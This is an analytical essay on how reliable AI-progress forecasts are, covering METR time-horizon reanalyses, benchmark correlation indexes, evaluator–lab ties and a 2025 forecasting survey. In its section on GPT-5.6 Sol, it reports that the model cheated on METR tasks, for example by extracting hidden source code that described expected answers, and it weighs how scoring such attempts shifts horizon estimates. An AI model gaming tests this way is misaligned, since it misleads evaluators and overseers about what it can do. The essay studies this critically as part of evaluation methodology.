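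For more distant targets, the shape of the curve takes over. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, shows by how much. METR works in two stages: it first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend through the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once, using a method that examiners have long used to compare students who sat the same exam. Each AI model gets an ability score, θ, and each task gets a difficulty, β. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is:

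P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs. It also includes a random amount for each task, because two tasks that both take an hour can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability depends on the model's release date. If ability rises linearly with that date, the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, and the best estimate of the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

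But ability may not rise in a straight line. The author tried four shapes, and they fitted the data about equally well. Their scores on a standard test of predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their calibration was almost identical. This table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The author uses 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated coder.

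| Shape of the ability curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law (free to speed up or slow down) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (growth speeds up) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
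| Saturating (growth levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach a time horizon of one month ten months apart, and a time horizon of 125 years 31 months apart. The choice of threshold makes an even bigger difference. On the linear curve alone, raising it from one month to 125 years delays the forecast date by almost four years. Someone who believes in the saturating curve can accept every number METR has published and expect AI to reach neither threshold.

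The author concludes that "your priors rule here", meaning that a forecaster's earlier beliefs decide the date. A fifth curve, on which ability becomes infinite at some date, shows this plainly. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so METR's data provided almost no information about it. The data do seem to count against some possibilities. For example, the power-law fit gave no support to growth slower than exponential. I'm not sure how much weight this deserves, since the saturating curve eventually slows down and fitted about as well as the others.

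A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out older models, and guessed that data going back to 2019 would favour a linear curve or one that speeds up slightly. After the author added all the available models, the four curves were even closer together, within about three points, though none fit the visible bend in the trend around 2024 well. The author also notes that the intervals in the table are too narrow because the method treats the human times as exactly known.

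### An error that moves every date

None of these choices protects a forecaster from an error in the data. Suppose the horizon is now h₀ and doubles every D months. It reaches a target H after

D × log₂(H/h₀) months

If the published horizon h₀ is k times too high, the forecast is too early by D × log₂k months, where D is the doubling time in months, whatever the target. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and a horizon ten times too high, a forecast for month-long tasks and one for 125-year tasks would both be about 14 months too early.

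A possible example comes from the same reanalysis, which claims that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long because METR in effect considers a task of average difficulty for its length, whereas a user faces a random task of that length, which may be much harder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis found 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a random task.

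Moving from the first definition to the second makes the linear curve's dates 20 months later at both thresholds, the power law's 12 to 14 months later, and the quadratic's 10 to 11 months later. Before the correction, the three dates for 125-year tasks at 80% success ranged from February 2030 to December 2032. If the correction is right, all three were too early. Asha and Ben's forecasts also gave different dates but relied on the same inflated score.

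It is still unsettled whether this is right. The METR researcher answered that METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and that its method is closer to the second definition than to the first. The author accepted that this description of METR's method had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also used the second definition. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as *long* as METR's. He suspected the gap between the two models came from tasks whose human times METR had estimated without anyone completing them. He said only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

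Such a correction would not change AISI's 4.2-month doubling time if the horizons of all models were too long by the same factor, because the slope of the curve would stay the same. But if Anthropic's 50% horizons were ten times too long, correcting them would move its forecast for two-week tasks from March 2027 to about April 2028, assuming a four-month doubling time.

### Lifland and Erdil on what benchmarks say about real work

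Two people can also agree about every future benchmark score and still forecast AGI more than a decade apart. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example in its analysis of a 2025 survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Around that time, his median date for AGI was about 2031. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI will take decades. According to Epoch AI, one crucial disagreement between them is how strongly a rising benchmark score shows that AI is getting closer to doing everything people can do.

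RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, has seven machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 1 means that the AI did as well as human experts, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13. But the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concludes that a good score on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI research can be automated.

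A randomised trial that METR ran with experienced open-source developers gives more direct evidence for Erdil's side. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. So METR has supplied well-known evidence to both sides. The developers' mistake is also a reason for caution about staff surveys like the one the AI Futures Project uses. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic employees thought AI had increased their output about fourfold. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower, and cite METR's research as a reason.

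Lifland's side can cite revenue as evidence, since customers pay for usefulness rather than benchmark scores. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of three leading AI companies was running at nearly twice what the median forecaster in the survey had expected. The AI Futures Project itself now relies less on benchmarks and gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

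The survey can't settle the argument between Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about what benchmark scores mean. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have shown only that it was better at predicting scores. To learn whether Lifland or Erdil is right, one would have to observe what happens to actual work as scores rise.

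This disagreement probably makes Lifland's and Erdil's errors less correlated than those of two forecasters who both extend METR's curve. If the main benchmarks turned out to be badly inflated, Lifland would have reason to move his forecast date later, but Erdil, who never trusted them much, would have little reason to change his.

### Ties between evaluators, AI companies and forecasters

Readers of a forecast need to know whether the people who produced its data had a stake in it, as well as which data it uses. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned and paid for the work, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this, and that the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's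 score. With o3, the best score rose from 2% to 24%, and 24% became the natural starting point for predicting the next year's score. Outsiders had no good way to rule out that OpenAI had cheated, although none of this shows that it did.

In a second example, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, but released a substantially different version to the public. Companies also often use non-standard prompts when they report their own models' scores, and outside testers often get much lower scores.

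The forecasters are a small group too. Clark wrote one of the ten forecasts in the table, co-wrote Anthropic's, and co-wrote the September paper with 21 others, so any agreement among the three partly reflects one person's views. His co-authors on the September paper include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. Their employers therefore don't necessarily endorse the paper, but its evidence is still not independent of the laboratories, because it relies on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

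Even the people who disagree tend to know one another. Erdil co-founded Epoch AI. Epoch AI's post about his disagreement with Lifland was a joint project with Lifland's organisation, and Lifland gave feedback on it. I don't think this makes the post unreliable, and such contact can remove errors. For example, the critic of METR's horizons corrected a mistake because a METR researcher replied to the criticism.

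Sarma and colleagues worry more about the field as a whole, where a single team or person typically builds each influential model and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They think correlated errors can also arise because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, that governments and philanthropists pay for evaluation outside the leading AI companies, and that benchmark makers disclose their funding.

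Their own review shows how hard this is. They thank Kokotajlo and Cotra for feedback, along with the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, and they used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for drafting. RAND's funders had no say in the findings, but the assessment is still connected to both the forecasters and the companies.

Complete separation from the companies would also limit what evaluators can measure. AISI chooses its own tasks and answers to the British government, but it can test an unreleased model only if a company provides access, as happened with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. Companies also hold the best data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as their internal productivity figures. An evaluator with no ties to them would have to guess at these from outside, which Sarma and colleagues think would be far less reliable. They suggest that a trusted consortium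 could pass such data to regulators or independent evaluators.

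## How far are the benchmarks separate pieces of evidence?

A forecaster who distrusts METR's series has dozens of other benchmarks to turn to, but much the same AI models come out on top of all of them. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. A value of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Subject matter made little difference. For pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and pairs in different categories, the medians were 0.68 and 0.79. (Epoch AI's write-up contradicts itself on which figure is which, and also on whether there were 17 benchmarks or 15.)

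Some of this agreement comes from the age of the models. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2 from 2019, so two benchmarks that both cover those years will agree whatever they measure. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with a narrower range, such as one covering only models released since December 2024, might give different rankings.

The ρ in the variance formula is a correlation between errors, not between scores. Twenty thermometers in one room rise and fall together because the temperature does, even if their errors are unrelated. Benchmark scores may likewise agree because they reflect real ability, or they may agree because the benchmarks share errors. If the agreement came entirely from shared error, and 0.73 were the error correlation, 38 benchmarks would provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent ones. If it came entirely from real ability, they could provide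 as much as 38 independent ones. The correlations alone don't show which point in that range is correct.

### One ability score per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method on which Epoch AI built the ECI. It gives every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and predicts scores with the formula that the reanalysis of METR's data applied to single tasks, where α is the slope:

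score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the prediction is 50%. On this scale GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, GPT-4o would score 39% and GPT-5 79%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Because the benchmarks were run on overlapping sets of models, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

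A fit that gives each model a single number accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the fit works, because it is tested on the same scores used to produce it and has roughly one adjustable number for every five scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes a different approach to much the same data. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. The first component captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model that does well on it does well on science questions, coding and competition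 maths alike. Half may be an overestimate, because many models had no score on many benchmarks and Epoch AI filled each gap from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which probably makes the scores look more one-dimensional than they are.

The second component only just stands out from what random data would produce. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and weak at vision and apparently maths. The top five were all Claude models, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

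Combining benchmarks in this way can also count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double the weight of its questions, because the fit would treat the halves as two benchmarks. An index of nearly 40 benchmarks will therefore lean towards whichever subjects have the most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

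### Does the ECI confirm METR's doubling time?

None of the ECI's 38 benchmarks is METR's task suite, so the ECI and METR's time horizons look like a good pair of separate measurements. Ho and colleagues tested how well ability scores predict horizons. They fitted a line from ability score to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from single benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average horizon every time, even though it tests software work, as METR's suite does.

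This supports METR's ranking of the models, but it is much weaker evidence about the growth rate. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gain 0.55 ability points a year, which they convert into a doubling of the time horizon roughly every four months (in their footnote) or five months (in their main text). They derived the conversion from METR's horizons, so the result does not independently confirm METR's estimate.

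Suppose ability rises by r points a year and the logarithm of the horizon rises by g. A line from one to the other then has a slope of about g/r. Multiplying this slope by a year's gain of r points gives

(g/r) × r = g

which is METR's own growth rate, whatever r was. The 38 benchmarks do provide evidence that progress has been fairly steady. They provide hardly any about how many months a doubling takes. Ho and colleagues' forecast of a 17-week horizon by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, depends on the same conversion.

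### Ability, training or selection

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated and each takes separate work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them at once.

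In the deep world, a higher score on any sound benchmark is some evidence about tasks that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it is evidence only about the task tested and whatever else the developer trained for. Scores will then keep rising together only as long as developers can afford to work on everything.

Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if a single ability determined performance on every task. Performance also differs between subjects. According to a researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper, time horizons in maths are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

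Training may also give the benchmarks a shared error. Companies train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can mark, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The METR co-author points out that automatically marked tasks will overstate real-world performance at least somewhat unless evaluators make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. If this training improves the models more on such tasks than on other work, METR's horizons and the ECI will both be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

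METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Better evidence would come from work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the improvement is not confined to public benchmarks. However, METR had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by March, while OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The models and tasks differ,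 and the estimates are OpenAI's own, but the gap is in the direction the training explanation would predict.

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. This unevenness fits the contingent world better than the deep one, although some jobs may simply be harder than others.

Models may also simply have seen the test questions in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the private ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can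 affect the estimate. The check can't rule out that companies train on tasks that resemble the private ones.

Selective publication could also make scores agree. Google announced Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led, and companies have little reason to publish disappointing scores. But Epoch AI runs several benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with the same setup for every model. These benchmarks have weights in the first component close to those of benchmarks whose scores came from elsewhere. Selective publication therefore probably strengthens the common factor without being its main cause.

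A subtler kind of selection occurs when people write the tests. The METR co-author says that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the models of the day partly determine which tests exist. It gives the apparent acceleration of 2024 as an example. Ho and colleagues found that ability rose by 0.35 points per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points per year afterwards. They call this consistent with METR's finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four. If the developers of the tests behind both findings chose tasks that the next models were likely to master, the agreement between the findings is weaker evidence than it seems.

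To tell the deep world from the contingent one, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

### Few long tasks, and fewer measured times

A faulty task can make a score too low or too high. If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model can't get full marks, and if there is a loophole, a model can pass without doing the work. METR (2026) found both kinds of problem when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. It removed 15 of the original tasks and changed another 53, which together made up 40% of the old suite. Usually the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring contained errors, but for 13 of the tasks METR changed only its estimate of how long a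 person needs to complete them.

Long tasks matter most for recent models, and METR has few of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR measured how long people took on just five of the 31, and the rest have estimated times. The number of these long tasks has more than doubled from 14 in the old suite, but the number with measured times has fallen from six to five.

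Even the measured times vary a lot. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true time, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose times METR overestimated, just as the highest marks in an exam tend to include some luck. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

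Running each model several times on every task adds limited evidence, because the result is often the same each time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A second run on those tasks adds almost nothing to the first. METR needs more tasks to narrow the uncertainty.

### How one curve produces every horizon

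METR reads a model's 20%, 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Rearranging the curve's formula, with h as the 50% horizon and b as the slope, gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), and the 20% horizon is h multiplied by the same amount, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon always equals the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of roughly ten. The formula therefore puts the 20% horizon at about 120 hours, four times as long as any task in the suite could be.

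Results on easy tasks can also change the estimate for hard ones. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because without those unexpected failures the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A forecaster who extends both horizons and gets similar dates has mostly confirmed the shape of METR's curve.

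METR's mistake, which it corrected in March 2026, also concerned the slope. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, a common way to keep estimates stable, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, which succeed on most tasks in the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The penalty had tended to lower the weakest models' horizons instead, so the published trend had also been slightly too steep.

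Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A version that gave all models the same slope did best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions another part of the curve, the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour, so a good part of the growth between those two models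 was in the range where difficulty hardly rises. Forecasts that extrapolate from that period may therefore overestimate growth in the next one.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest uncertainty in any of METR's results comes from a question about scoring. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

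| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the tasks without cheating.

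METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but a forecaster who then cites the judgement as a sign that the trend is continuing is using the trend to confirm itself.

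### How far a correction moves a forecast

The next table shows how far each of METR's corrections and alternatives would move a forecast date if it changed only the starting horizon and left the doubling time at 4.3 months.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Forecast date moves |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 correction | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.4 months later |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | About 30% shorter (0% to 60%) | 2.2 months later (0 to 5.7) |
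| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.7 months later |
| Private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% shorter | 3.2 months later |
| Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts | 71 hours instead of 11.3 | 11 months earlier |
| Counting them as successes | More than 270 hours instead of 11.3 | At least 19 months earlier |

Most of these shifts are small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. The March correction got a lot of attention, but it moves a forecast date by six weeks at most. The treatment of cheating matters much more, and it may differ between evaluations because it can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions.

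Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts more, because their effect grows with the distance to the target. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looked for such errors by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, which would offset some of the reductions in the table. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the analysis couldn't test and that might still affect the doubling time.

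Changing the tasks has a bigger effect. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. New evaluation software explains a small share of these changes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised trend measures something slightly different.

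To see what this does to a forecast, take Claude Opus 4.5 as the starting point and a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as the target. The old suite gives a horizon of 289 minutes and the new one 320:

Old suite: 165 × log₂(10,020 / 289) ≈ 844 days

New suite: 131 × log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 651 days

The forecast date moves 193 days earlier without any change in the AI models. About 19 of those days come from the higher starting horizon and the other 174 from the shorter doubling time. The AI Futures Project's model also uses the METR series as an input, so a revision like this would tend to make its dates earlier too. Such a shift would not be evidence that the project's forecasters had learned something new about AI.

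### From a private index to a public forecast

An error can also pass through several organisations before it reaches a forecast. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Its assessment drew partly on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic calculates itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

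Anthropic's index partly overlaps with the public one. *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes, reports that the index adapts Epoch AI's method and covers about 300 models, with most of the model data from Epoch AI's public collection. Most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own, so an error in a public benchmark would have only a limited effect on Anthropic's index, but a weakness in the method could affect both indexes.

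Acceleration is hard to detect reliably in this kind of index. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it wrongly found acceleration 38% of the time on average. That rate doesn't apply to METR's assessment, which used different data and also drew on interviews and internal records. METR gave very little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

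One day after METR published its assessment, Cotra used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her forecast is therefore not a separate check on the 1.9 figure.

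## What does a laboratory's announcement do to forecasts?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model with test scores far above those of earlier models. A survey about AI progress in 2025 happened to be open at the time, so some people answered before the announcement and others after.

### The AI Digest survey

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe the survey in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. They ran it for AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, with the option to skip any question. For each benchmark, the organisers supplied a short briefing on what it contains, how well people do on it and the best AI score so far, so respondents saw much the same starting figures.

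The respondents also had similar views. The organisers recruited them through their own networks, their mailing list and Twitter, where well-known forecasters such as Cotra shared their answers. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Most of the respondents had worked on or studied AI, but few for more than five years.

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025:

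| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning tasks) | 0.60 before o3, 0.61 after | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% before o3, 71.7% after | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% before o3, 24% after | 40% | 40.7% |
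| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | None: OpenAI removed the category |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
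| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Some of the outcomes are less reliable than they look, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

### Forecasts before and after o3

The o3 announcement made the biggest difference to forecasts on FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11% before the announcement, about 30 points below the eventual result, and roughly 51% afterwards, about 10 points too high. As Binksmith and colleagues point out, o3's score of 24% had already passed the earlier median, so that forecast was out of date before 2025 began.

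The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The earlier group was far too low and the later group somewhat too high, so the combined median fell near the correct value. The median would probably have been near 11% if everyone had answered in early December and near 51% if everyone had waited until January.

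Even so, the later group was much closer. Its members had all seen the same score from OpenAI, so if that score had been badly wrong, it would have misled all of them. But their shared error was only about a third as large as the earlier group's, and adding forecasters without new information could not have reduced it that much.

A shared source can make forecasts both more alike and more accurate. Suppose Asha forecasts 5% before the announcement and Ben forecasts 20%. After hearing about o3, Asha moves to 45% and Ben to 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 5, and both forecasts are now much closer to the actual figure of 40.7%. A reader who went back to the old forecasts because the new ones shared a source would do worse. The old forecasts weren't independent either, since both started from a best score of 2% and neither took account of o3.

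People who answered late also tended to rank higher on the leaderboard, which covers all the questions. The AI Futures Project reports that Thomas Larsen, one of its staff, came 16th overall and 14th among those who answered after o3 was announced. So only two of the top 16 answered before the announcement, although a third of all the forecasters did. Kokotajlo came eighth among the early respondents but 41st overall.

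A weakness of these comparisons is that different people answered at different times. The later respondents may already have been more optimistic, perhaps because they followed one of the forecasters who had shared their answers. They had also seen several more weeks of other news, and the organisers updated some of the figures in the briefings while the survey was open. A change of audience is very unlikely to have moved the FrontierMath median by 40 points, but it could account for much of the difference on questions where the two groups differed less. To measure the effect of an announcement properly, the organisers would have to ask the same people again afterwards.

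On SWE-bench Verified, the announcement may have made forecasts worse. Epoch AI found that some respondents had started from o3's score of about 72% and argued that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum from there. But Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. The best score from a single attempt was 62%.

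Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise steadily. Going from 71.7% to the median forecast of 88% adds about 1.06 to the log-odds. The same increase from 62% gives about 83%, close to the actual score of 80.9%. This is only a rough check, since the median of 88% includes people who answered before o3, and Epoch AI thinks the overestimate could be chance.

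The FrontierMath question also ran on two public platforms. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders chose between ranges, the highest of which was 30% to 100%. They ended up giving that range a probability of 89%, which doesn't show whether to expect a score of 35% or 90%, and the page now links to a duplicate market with better ranges. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters. This is close to the survey's 40%, but it may not be independent confirmation, because the wording came from the survey and anyone who forecast after December could have used the same o3 score. The 42.4% may also date from late in 2025, when there was much less left to predict.

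### When everyone starts from an old figure

The organisers told everyone in their briefing that the best score on Cybench was 35%. They learned only later that OpenAI's o1 model had scored 45% in a test by the US AI Safety Institute. The test was part of a joint evaluation with the institute's British counterpart, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises. The organisers' revenue figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's annualised revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion.

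The median forecasts were too low by 20 points for Cybench and $14.4 billion for revenue. The share of these errors that the old figures explain depends on how forecasters got from the starting figure to a forecast. The table assumes they would have made the same change from the newer figure.

| Question | Change from the starting figure | Forecast from the newer figure | Underestimate explained | Underestimate left |
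|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Add 27 points | 72% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Cybench | Same distance along an S-curve | 71% | 9 points | 11 points |
| Revenue | Multiply by 3.4 | $21.8 billion | $5.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Revenue | Add $11.3 billion | $17.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $12.7 billion |

The old score accounts for about half of the Cybench error. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, so it is more realistic to treat the revenue forecasts as multiples of the starting figure. On that assumption, the old figure accounts for about 40% of the error. Most of the rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold from its true level, while the median forecast assumed 3.4-fold growth. Epoch AI instead assumes that revenue triples and gets $19.2 billion, which would still have been far too low.

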